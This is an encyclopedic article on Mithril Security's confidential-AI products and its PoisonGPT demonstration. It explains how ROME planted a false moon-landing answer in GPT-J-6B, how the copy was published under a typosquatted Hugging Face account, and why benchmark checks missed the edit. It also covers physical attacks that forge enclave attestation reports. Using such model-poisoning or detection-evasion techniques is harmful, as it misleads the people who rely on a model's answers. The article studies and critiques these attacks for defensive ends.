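# Mithril Security and PoisonGPT: a tampered open model and the search for proof of where models come from

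## The company and its tools for confidential AI

Mithril Security was a Paris startup that built open-source software for running AI models on data that the models' operators could not read. It is best known for PoisonGPT, a July 2023 demonstration. Its staff altered one fact inside GPT-J-6B, a language model that anyone can download. They then uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, under a name resembling the real maker's. H Company, a far richer Paris startup that makes AI agents, bought Mithril in 2024 or 2025.

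Daniel Huynh, Raphaël Millet and Mehdi Bessaa founded the company in April 2021, with Huynh as chief executive, Millet running operations and Bessaa as chief technology officer. Huynh had spent 2020 at Microsoft working on methods that let an AI provider process data without seeing it. Millet had been a consultant to banks that wanted AI services. Huynh recounted in *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI* that Millet had struggled even to evaluate cloud products without either weakening security or paying for machines on site. The founders began remotely during the pandemic and later took offices at Station F, a startup campus in Paris.

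Mithril Security's only funding round on record was small, at €1.2 million. Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI* lists as investors two French funds (CyberImpact and Polytechnique Venture), the Japanese fund ITFarm, and an incubator at UC Berkeley. Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round* (2023) dates the news to 26 May 2023, but Huynh puts the round in 2022, so the company probably announced the money some months after raising it.

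Anyone who uses a model on somebody else's server has to give that server access to their data. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk and crossing a network, but the model needs readable text, so the text sits briefly unencrypted in the server's memory. An intruder or an employee of the operator could copy it there, and the operator itself could keep it and train on it. A hospital or a bank can avoid these risks by running the model on its own machines, if it can afford the hardware and find people to maintain it. Mithril wanted to offer a hosted model with the privacy of a local one, and Millet compared this goal to what HTTPS, the standard for encrypted connections, had done for the web.

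### How an enclave handles a hospital record

Mithril's answer was the secure enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read or change its contents. In the usual design, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The industry calls this approach confidential computing and often calls the enclave a trusted execution environment.

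Isolation alone would not help a distant user, who cannot see whether the server has an enclave at all. That is the job of remote attestation, a signed hardware report that lets the user check which software a machine is running. Suppose a hospital wants a hosted model to summarise one patient's record:

1. The operator loads the model server into an enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded code, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. Inside the enclave, the server creates the certificate and the secret key that it will use for encrypted connections.
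2. The hospital's client program connects and receives the signed report, which contains the fingerprint of the code and a hash of the server's certificate. The record is still on the hospital's computer.
3. The client checks that the signature on the report traces back to genuine hardware, that the fingerprint matches the published code, and that the certificate in the report is the one in use on this connection. If any check fails, the client hangs up.
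4. Only now does the client encrypt the record and send it. The operator's network carries text that the operator cannot read.
5. The enclave decrypts the record, and the model writes its summary.
6. The enclave encrypts the summary and sends it back, and the client decrypts it for the doctor.

The certificate check in the third step prevents a malicious server from fetching a valid report from an honest server, passing it along, and collecting the record for itself. Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* describes this protection, which ties the report to the connection (TLS is the protocol underneath HTTPS). Intel's enclaves let a client accept either one exact piece of code, identified by its fingerprint, or anything that a given vendor has signed. Mithril chose the exact code because the alternative would have required users to trust whatever Mithril signed.

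The hospital still has to trust several parties, including the chip maker, whose hardware and firmware everything else depends on, and whoever physically houses the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the enclave technology in AMD's server processors, notes that, oddly, the cloud company a user distrusts as operator of the software is typically the same one the user must trust not to tamper with the hardware.

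An enclave protects the environment a program runs in but doesn't control what the program does. A server written to leak every record would still pass attestation with an accurate fingerprint, so someone has to read the source code. The fingerprint also has to cover everything that can affect what the program does, which is difficult. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one case, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system read configuration files after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

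Even the certificate check now looks weaker than it did. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine. SC Media names affected systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems, but not Mithril's. However, Mithril's system relied on the same kind of binding, which Huynh had presented in 2023 as eliminating the risk.

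### From BlindAI to BlindChat

The company's first product, BlindAI, put a small model server inside Intel SGX, the enclave technology in some Intel processors. It accepted models only in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and ran on ordinary processors without the graphics chips (GPUs) that large language models need.

BlindAI is also the only Mithril product that outsiders audited. Mithril hired the security firm Quarkslab, which spent 40 days on the audit between January and March 2023. The auditors surveyed known attacks on SGX, drew up a threat model and then tested the server. They reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they classed as informative (Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, 2023). The vulnerability allowed a user to knock the server offline by uploading many models and exhausting its memory. The weaknesses included sloppy error handling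 and a data-encoding library that its author no longer maintained.

Goudarzi and colleagues found nothing that exposed user data. But their audit left out the client program, which does the attestation check that the hospital's safety depends on. They advised Mithril to harden the client because it could "easily become an entrypoint for malicious actors."

In its reply, *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023), Mithril said it had moved model uploads to a port meant only for administrators, which blocked that attack. It conceded that similar attacks remained possible because SGX does not protect against an operator or attacker who stops the service. It also defended its use of a little-known web library. The popular libraries assume that the operating system is honest, but code inside an enclave can't rely on that. Mithril preferred a library small enough for its staff to read, though it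 admitted that this library probably had bugs the popular ones did not. A year later, Millet wrote in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that Quarkslab had found no vulnerabilities, although it had found a minor one.

BlindBox, which followed in spring 2023, could run a wider range of software than BlindAI. Developers could package a whole application as a Docker image (a standard bundle of a program and everything it needs), and BlindBox would cut off its network access and run it on Microsoft's Azure cloud inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. SGX isolates a single program that developers have to write to fit, whereas SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine, so existing software can run largely unchanged. In *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs*, Huynh quoted two early partners, one that made digital forensics tools and another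 that wanted to transcribe voice notes for doctors in Britain's National Health Service.

The company's worked example was a coding assistant for firms unwilling to send proprietary code to an outside provider. In the introduction to *Ai-Assisted Code Generation With Privacy Guarantees*, Huynh promises to use StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode project, but then deploys SantaCoder, another BigCode model. A developer's client first checked that it had reached a genuine SEV-SNP machine, and that this was a genuine Azure machine running in production mode, since debug mode would let the operator look inside. If either check failed, the client refused to connect. These checks verify the machine but not which model is running on it, which matters a good deal for the argument Mithril was about to make with PoisonGPT.

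BlindBox still could not use GPUs. Millet wrote that Nvidia had no GPU with confidential computing available when Mithril began its next redesign in mid-2023, so the company built a workaround called BlindLlama. Instead of a hardware enclave, it used a stripped-down operating system without remote login, logs or any other means of access. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or a cloud provider's virtual version of one, recorded hashes of the software the machine loaded, then signed the record. Mithril called this an enclave too, but it used the term loosely, because software rather than hardware kept administrators out. The cloud provider also endorsed the TPM's signature, so users had to trust the provider for more than the physical safety of the machine.

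BlindLlama was also unfinished, as Mithril openly acknowledged. In *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability*, Huynh described a client that sends data only after verifying the server. But the roadmap in Mithril Security's *Welcome to BlindLlama!* labels the first version, due in early September 2023, "not attestable", and on the same page Mithril told users not to send it anything confidential. Mithril planned to have attestation working in October and a version ready for audit in December. In mid-2024 BlindLlama still ran only on Azure.

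Mithril presented this work to the public through BlindChat, a chat assistant in the style of ChatGPT. The first version ran a model entirely inside the user's browser, so the data never left and no enclave was needed. It drew over 1,000 users in its first weeks, but it was slow, and 30% of those who tried it used mobile devices, most of which could not handle it. The second version sent prompts to Llama 2 70B, running on BlindLlama. Llama 2 70B is a large open-weight model from Meta, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Millet kept the assistant free and, in *BlindChat*, called it "essentially a showcase product".

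OpenAI supported the GPU work through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which it launched in June 2023 to fund AI projects that help defenders. Huynh writes in *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI* that the money was for extending the system to applications that, like real AI services, have many parts working together, and for a custom operating system that would let users check every layer.

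Few of these projects lasted long. Mithril stopped maintaining BlindAI because it was tied to Intel processors that were too slow. It also dropped BastionLab, a tool for letting outside researchers analyse a hospital's data without seeing individual patients, because the privacy mathematics had to be built into every operation and few organisations were ready to share data that way. BlindLlama replaced BlindBox within months. The company found so little demand in 2023 for AICert, its planned tool for proving how a model was trained, that it postponed the launch, though it later returned to the project. A customer choosing a security product in those years would have seen a supplier that replaced its main product about once a year. Huynh blamed an immature market more than once, and he may have been right.

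### AIGovTool

In the second half of 2023, Mithril built AIGovTool with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. AIGovTool uses an enclave to protect the model from whoever runs it, rather than to protect the user's data from that operator, as in the hospital's case. Mithril and FLI meant it to show that hardware could enforce rules on how people use a model.

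In this setting, an owner, the "custodian", leases a valuable model to a "borrower" with its own servers. Normally the borrower could copy the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs. With AIGovTool, the borrower starts an enclave that contains no model. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and proves by attestation that it is running the agreed code. The custodian then sends the weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has queries left in the agreed budget. When the budget runs out, the custodian can grant more queries or refuse.

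The same dependence lets the custodian switch the model off. If the custodian shuts down its server, no query gets approval and the borrower can't use the model. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* demonstrates all this with COVIDNet, a small medical model, on an Intel SGX machine.

AIGovTool could cap or end a borrower's use of a model, but it could not tell a harmful request from a harmless one because its budget only counted queries. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledges that the AIGovTool prototype was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. It also describes a scenario in which the United States leases advanced models to allied countries under such controls.

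### Physical attacks on enclaves

Those hardware attacks have since become much cheaper. In 2025 several academic teams broke Intel's and AMD's enclaves with a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. One such attack, TEE.fail, used parts costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The researchers extracted secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. An attacker with a stolen signing key can produce a valid report for an unprotected machine, and the team showed that this also undermined Nvidia's confidential GPUs. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described a device that makes a server keep using out-of-date memory contents. Its researchers could also forge attestation reports on Intel's newer enclaves, known as TDX.

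Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 work by saying that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position and announces no fix. The reply is defensible for the hospital, because its record sits in a large cloud provider's guarded building. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, also says that machines in those places are harder to reach.

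The reply is much less reassuring for AIGovTool, where the untrusted party is the borrower, who owns the server and can open it at leisure. Mithril's prototype ran on a third-generation Intel Xeon, the generation that the first two attacks of 2025 affected, according to Intel's notice. Anyone reviving the design would need different hardware in any case, because Intel is retiring SGX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that the Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it.

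### Web agents and the sale to H Company

In 2024 Huynh took up LaVague, an open-source framework for building AI agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Mithril continued its work on enclaves and certificates, but by the time of the sale the press was describing it mainly as a maker of tools for web agents and only secondarily as a privacy company.

The buyer, H Company, had raised $220 million in its first funding round in 2024. The date of the purchase is uncertain. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (3 June 2025) says that H "quietly acquired" Mithril in 2024, while the company database Dealroom lists the acquisition under May 2025. Mithril was still presenting itself as a separate company on 23 July 2024, when Millet signed *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) on its behalf with Anthony Aguirre of FLI. The deal most likely closed in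 the second half of 2024 and became public in May 2025. Sifted interviewed H's chief executive for its article, which makes its dating somewhat more credible, but neither source gives an exact day or a price.

H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, told Sifted that H had bought Mithril for its security work "and for talent in that field." He said the web automation product "was not our angle" and that H was not using the technology in its own products.

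Larger companies have since adopted the idea Mithril started with. Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp inside enclaves. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought Opaque Systems, a startup whose technology lets AI systems work on sensitive data under hardware protection, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*.

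## How PoisonGPT was made, published and tested

Huynh and a co-author, Jade Hardouin, announced PoisonGPT in July 2023 with a hypothetical story about a school that wants a chatbot to teach history. The school chooses GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, downloads it from Hugging Face and shares it with its students. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the chatbot names Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first human in space but never went to the moon. The chatbot's answer to a second question, on another subject, looks correct, so the school has little reason to suspect a problem.

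Even without tampering, GPT-J would have been a poor choice for a tutor. On the genuine model's Hugging Face page, EleutherAI tells users never to depend on it for accurate facts and says it will not respond the way ChatGPT does, because ChatGPT had extra training in following instructions. But the scenario only requires a developer who trusts a downloaded model, and the editing method is not specific to GPT-J.

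### How ROME rewrites one fact

That method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study where a language model stores its facts.

A model like GPT-J splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Meng and colleagues suspected that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers store facts.

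To check, they used a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", through a model three times. On the first run, they ran the model normally and recorded every internal vector. On the second, they added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, here the Space Needle, which usually made the model's answer wrong. On the third, they kept the noise but restored a single recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

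In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. At that token, the feed-forward networks mattered far more than attention. The results for GPT-J were similar.

Someone who only wants to plant a falsehood can skip the tracing and reuse a layer that already works for the model. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, used ROME with the default layer from a software library. It also tried ROME on Llama 2, a newer model than GPT-J.

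Once the layer is chosen, ROME treats that layer's feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. The first half of the network turns a token's vector into another vector, the key. At the last token of a name, the key roughly identifies the subject. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix (a grid of learned numbers), which is the only part of the model ROME changes. The product is the value, which carries what the model has stored about the subject.

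For PoisonGPT, the subject was "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer was "Yuri Gagarin". ROME computes the key by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject, then averaging the keys at the last token. Averaging makes the edit less dependent on any one context.

ROME finds the new value through a small search, with all the model's weights held fixed. It looks for a vector that makes the model as likely as possible to continue with "Yuri Gagarin" when the vector replaces the network's normal output at that token. To avoid changing how the model classifies the subject, ROME penalizes vectors that alter the model's completions of "[subject] is a".

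With the key and the value in hand, ROME computes the edited matrix directly:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the original matrix and W' is the edited one.
- k\* is the subject's key and v\* is the new value, both written as columns of numbers.
- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the model produces on ordinary text. It records which directions those keys tend to point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia articles. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
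- The raised ᵀ is the transpose, which turns a column into a row (and swaps the rows and columns of a matrix).
- Λ is a column: the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix now gives, Wk\*, divided by a single number.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. If W is already the best fit between the old keys K and their values V, then WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix W' must fit the old pairs as closely as possible while satisfying W'k\* = v\*. That constraint adds one term, giving W'C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W' − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ on the right gives the update. The constraint also determines Λ. ROME therefore adds a rank-one matrix to W, meaning one column multiplied by one row.

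### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy case shows how the update affects other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let the subject's key be k\* = (1, 0) and the new value be v\* = (0, 1).

Before the edit, Wk\* is (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The divisor is k\*ᵀk\* = 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding the identity gives W', with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

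| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), an overlapping subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edited subject gets its new value, and the unrelated key keeps its old one exactly because it is at right angles to k\*. The third key points partly in the same direction as k\*, so its value changes by 0.6 times as much as the edited subject's. Even an edit as narrow as the mathematics allows can unintentionally change subjects whose keys resemble the target's.

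In a real model, C is not the identity, and its inverse shrinks the edit along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. This reduces the damage to common keys but does not eliminate it.

Some overlap also helps the attacker. The student in the scenario asks about the first *person* to *set foot* on the moon, but Mithril edited a different phrase. The false answer appears only if the key for the student's wording is close enough to the key for Mithril's.

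### What ROME did to GPT-J in 2022

A year before PoisonGPT, Meng and colleagues had measured both the success and the leakage of such edits on GPT-J. They built a collection of false statements, each paired with the true one, and tested edits on 2,000 of them. After each edit, they checked whether the model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one, first on the edited prompt and then on rewordings of it. They also tested neighbouring subjects, which share the original fact and should have kept it. For instance, if an edit moved the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the model should still have placed the Louvre in Paris.

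| GPT-J | Prefers the false answer, edited prompt | Prefers the false answer, reworded prompts | Prefers the true answer, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| After ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the false statement, planted the falsehood just as reliably but also corrupted the model's answers about related subjects. ROME suited Mithril's purpose better because students would soon have noticed a tutor that named Gagarin in every answer about space.

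A model can assign a false answer a higher probability than the true one without giving it, but the margins here were large. The false answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 99.4 percentage points on the edited prompt and 74.1 points on rewordings. With the smaller lead on rewordings, a student who phrased the question differently could still sometimes get the true answer.

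Scores on nearby facts fell slightly, by about four points. Huynh and Hardouin nevertheless wrote that an edited model stays accurate on every prompt except the target. The 2022 figures contradict that as a general claim. The post reports no test of nearby facts, such as who first walked in space, so PoisonGPT's edit may have affected them less or more than the average edit does.

Other side effects did not show up in the automatic scores. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME with text from models changed by constrained fine-tuning. They more often judged the ROME text consistent with the planted fact, but also somewhat less fluent. Edits could also make a model misstate what kind of thing it was describing. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft had developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game in one sample as a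 standard for Microsoft Office.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. Mithril specified only one, which changed the name the model gave when asked about the moon landing. A student who asked the tutor what Neil Armstrong was famous for might well still have been told about the moon landing.

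None of this takes much computing power. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one professional graphics card, once the statistics for C were ready. Meng and colleagues had warned that direct editing could put "malicious misinformation" into a model. Mithril Security did this with PoisonGPT, and its own contribution was to publish the edited model where people download models.

### The EleuterAI account

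Mithril put the model on Hugging Face under its own name and through a new account called EleuterAI. The copy under its own name, Mithril Security's *mithril-security/gpt-j-6B* (2023), dates from 2 July 2023. The new account's name left out the "h" in EleutherAI, the maker of the original model. Security researchers call publishing under a slight misspelling of a trusted name "typosquatting".

Mithril stated on the fake page that the page did not belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). It did not disclose that it had rigged the model to give a false answer. Someone who only typed the model's name into a program would not have seen either disclaimer.

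The model had more than 40 downloads before it was taken down. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded it almost certainly knew about the tampering and wanted to study it, and that hardly anyone would have left out the "h" by accident. That is plausible, but the download count can't show whether it is true, so the demonstration offers no evidence that anyone was fooled.

Huynh had been in touch with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned it. He later said he saw the model as a mostly educational example with little impact, and conceded that more coordination "could have been useful".

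Hugging Face disabled the repository after the post appeared. The notice on the *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B* page cites a breach of the platform's terms of service and content guidelines, and a spokeswoman told Vice that the policy forbids intentionally deceptive content. In a note added to the post, Huynh and Hardouin said the repository was disabled because they had publicly admitted the model was malicious. They directed anyone who wanted to test it to the copy under Mithril's name. Because Mithril had told everyone where the altered fact was, it is hard to tell from the removal whether Hugging Face could have found it unaided.

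The copy under Mithril Security's own name, *mithril-security/gpt-j-6B*, stayed up, and anyone could still download it in March 2026. It had no description page and so no warning about Gagarin. Its continued availability suggests that Hugging Face objected more to the deception about who had made the model than to the weights. The site scans weight files for hidden program code, and on this copy it listed three routine components for storing data. The scan could not have detected the edit, because ROME only changes numbers in the weights and adds no code.

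### A false name and altered weights

PoisonGPT combined two risks that call for different defences. Huynh and Hardouin marked impersonation as an optional step in the attack. They wrote that impersonation was not difficult to defend against, because it relied on a user's typing error and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name.

They somewhat underestimated this risk. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. A program that still pointed to the old address could then download a stranger's model, even if nobody had mistyped the name.

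Lookalike pages have also carried real attacks. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found one that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) puts the downloads at over 200,000, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the figures were almost certainly inflated to make the page look legitimate. The attackers did not need to edit a model's weights, because they used a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

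Altered weights are a harder problem than false publisher names because an attacker can distribute them without impersonating anyone. The attacker can edit a model, improve it in some visible way and publish it openly under a new brand. Huynh and Hardouin imagined a state spending enough to take such a model to the top of Hugging Face's public rankings. Users could not detect the tampering by checking the spelling of the publisher's name. They would have to examine the model itself, and the post claims that standard benchmarks would miss the falsehood.

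### The ToxiGen result

The evidence for that claim is one comparison. Huynh and Hardouin ran the original GPT-J and the edited copy on the ToxiGen benchmark and found a 0.1% difference in accuracy. They concluded that if the original had met a pass mark set by a hosting site, the edited model would have met it too.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate *ToxiGen*, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, to improve software that detects hateful language. About half the statements are toxic and half benign. Nearly all the toxic ones avoid slurs and swearing, so that filters can't rely on a list of bad words. As a benchmark for a language model, ToxiGen measures whether the model can tell the hateful statements from the harmless ones. It doesn't test factual knowledge, so a model could output the false statement that Gagarin landed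 on the moon without lowering its score.

The comparison offers some evidence, though weak, that the edit had not broken the model generally. The post gives the difference between the two scores but not the scores themselves. On a test split evenly between toxic and benign statements, random guessing gets about half right. If GPT-J scored close to that, the edited model could have matched it by also doing little better than guessing, even if the edit had damaged it in other ways.

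Huynh and Hardouin had a better argument that does not depend on ToxiGen. The attacker chooses one fact out of millions to change, and benchmark writers have to keep thinking of questions that might expose the change. Even a test that includes the right question may not help if its users look only at the total score. For example, if a history quiz of 1,000 questions has one about the first man on the moon, a model that does worse than the original only on that question loses 0.1 percentage points, the same as the ToxiGen gap that Huynh and Hardouin treated as negligible in their post.

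### What a fair detection test would need

A fair test would compare individual answers to factual questions, with each question worded several ways. The testers should not know which fact the attacker changed, because anyone who does can catch PoisonGPT with a single question, and that result proves as little as the ToxiGen score does.

The choice of questions also matters, as the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL show. When Meng and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on randomly chosen unrelated facts, it seemed almost harmless, with accuracy falling from 24.2% to 23.2%. When they asked about neighbouring subjects in their own dataset, the share of cases in which the model preferred the correct answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Side effects are concentrated near the edited fact, so a tester who doesn't know which fact was edited has to cover whole groups of related subjects. Even near the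 edited fact, ROME leaves only faint traces, and GPT-J's many ordinary errors could hide them.

The tester would therefore need many edited models, mixed with clean ones and with models fine-tuned for legitimate reasons, since legitimate fine-tuning also changes answers. Only such a mixture can show how often a detection method misses a poisoned model and how often it flags a harmless one. Huynh and Hardouin raised this trade-off but did not measure it.

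The test should also state whether the defender has a trusted original. EleutherAI's genuine model was public, so comparing its weights with PoisonGPT's would have exposed the edit without questioning the model. The weights would differ in only one matrix of one layer, and the difference would have rank one, apart from rounding. Ordinary retraining is unlikely to leave that pattern. Comparing file hashes is simpler but cruder, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. A defender who has only the suspect model can make neither comparison, and would benefit most from questioning the model or having a reliable record of its origin.

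## How people reacted, and what later evidence shows

PoisonGPT drew press coverage within days, and several writers noticed that it was also an advertisement. Vice called it a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". KnowBe4's *[Discovered] An evil new AI disinformation attack called 'PoisonGPT'* has a more alarming title, but it introduces Mithril's product with the words "here is the pitch".

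Others treated the demonstration as a lesson for businesses. Analytics India Magazine described it as a penetration test and argued that companies adopting language models need stricter and more transparent security. The label doesn't really fit, because penetration testers have the owner's permission and Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload. *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (Love, 2023) summarised coverage by the technology site The Register and passed on a warning that third-party models may contain malicious code, which is true of some models but not of PoisonGPT.

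Love reported that Hugging Face suggested three remedies: safer file formats, better documentation and more feedback from users. Safer file formats stop hidden code from running when someone loads a model, but they don't protect against a false fact in the weights.

Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, gave Vice a fuller answer. She agreed with Mithril that the provenance of models and data was a key issue. But she said that Mithril's framing served "as an advertisement for their company", and that Mithril had actually shown how little users know about training data. This was an odd reading of the attack, because EleutherAI had already made GPT-J's training data public and ROME edits a model after training, so documenting the data would not have revealed the tampering. Tousignant also wanted the data to be "verifiably connected to the model", which is much closer to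 what Mithril was proposing.

She added that Hugging Face's procedures already limited how far such a model could spread. The 40 or so downloads are consistent with this but can't confirm it. But she conceded that the best methods for examining models could miss critical aspects of their behaviour, which is roughly what Mithril had set out to show.

### Objections to the demonstration

Mithril had a product to sell, AICert. Huynh and Hardouin invited readers to join its waiting list before describing the attack and again at the end. Huynh's regret about the lack of coordination with Hugging Face was also partly commercial. He told Vice that more coordination would have helped "to properly market our findings".

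Mithril had a commercial motive, but its demonstration can be checked, because the company published the code for the edit and anyone with the weights can ask the model about the moon. The motive is a better reason to examine whether the attack justifies the remedy. Huynh and Hardouin wrote that there was no way to know where models came from, and proposed cryptographic proof as the remedy. But a user who wanted GPT-J could have caught this particular fake for free by comparing it with EleutherAI's copy. Hugging Face also had an interest, since a hosting site looks better if the problem is poor documentation by model makers than if it is weak checks on uploads.

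The lookalike account is harder to defend. If Huynh was right that hardly anyone would have mistyped the name, the upload did little harm, but it also gave little evidence about whether misspelled names fool people.

Mithril could have made its technical point under its own name. Mithril Security's Hugging Face page also lists a model called falcon-7b-backdoor, last updated the day before the edited GPT-J. Whatever the file contains, people can at least see from its name that it may have a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

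Other researchers have tested similar risks more carefully. One example is in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ChatGPT had been telling people to install a software package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Researchers uploaded an empty package under that name and counted over 30,000 downloads. This exposed nobody to anything harmful and gave a rough measure of demand for the invented package. PoisonGPT lacks this kind of evidence. Unit 42, which found that strangers could take over abandoned account names, reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

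A sceptic could also say that every download site carries this risk, and that is true of distribution. MITRE's catalogue includes torchtriton, a malicious package that someone uploaded to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and some users' machines installed the malicious version because their software gave PyPI priority over other sources. It then sent out password files, access keys and other data from those machines.

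A user who suspects tampering can inspect ordinary software more easily than a model. A programmer can read torchtriton's code and find the part that copies files, but nobody can find the altered fact about Gagarin by reading GPT-J's six billion numbers. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, makes this point in its guide *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, which calls models "binary black boxes" that offer little to anyone who inspects them without running them.

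Another objection is that open models already state plenty of falsehoods without being tampered with. The unsigned article *Poisoned AI Models* raises this objection and replies that a planted falsehood is more insidious because it is targeted and stays hidden until someone asks the right question. This is a good reply, because ordinary errors aren't chosen to serve anyone's purpose, whereas an attacker can choose one that benefits them, such as a false claim about a candidate or a drug, and make the model repeat it reliably.

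The complaint is partly fair for GPT-J, which was unreliable before anyone edited it. The attack is more worrying with a model good enough that people no longer check its answers.

### How precise the edit was

Huynh and Hardouin repeatedly used "surgically" to describe how they had edited the model. *Poisoned AI Models* reproduces an answer that is a useful test of that word. Asked who first landed on the moon, the model named Gagarin and gave the date as 12 April 1961. The edit had changed the name, and the model then added the date of Gagarin's real flight into orbit, eight years before anyone landed on the moon.

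A student who knew that the moon landing was in 1969 could have spotted the lie from its date. An attacker who wanted a more convincing story would have to change the date as well, and then perhaps the spacecraft, the crew and what Neil Armstrong was famous for. Each extra edit would make the model less likely to contradict itself but would also give a tester more to find.

Huynh and Hardouin's example also conflicts with their claim that an edited model stays accurate on every prompt except the target. They wrote that a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome would consistently answer related questions as though the tower were there. Someone who asked how to reach the tower from the Louvre would therefore get a wrong answer, even though that question isn't the target prompt.

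*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, 2025), a later set of research slides from Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same overstatement. It describes ROME as preserving all other associations "by construction", but ROME only limits the damage to them.

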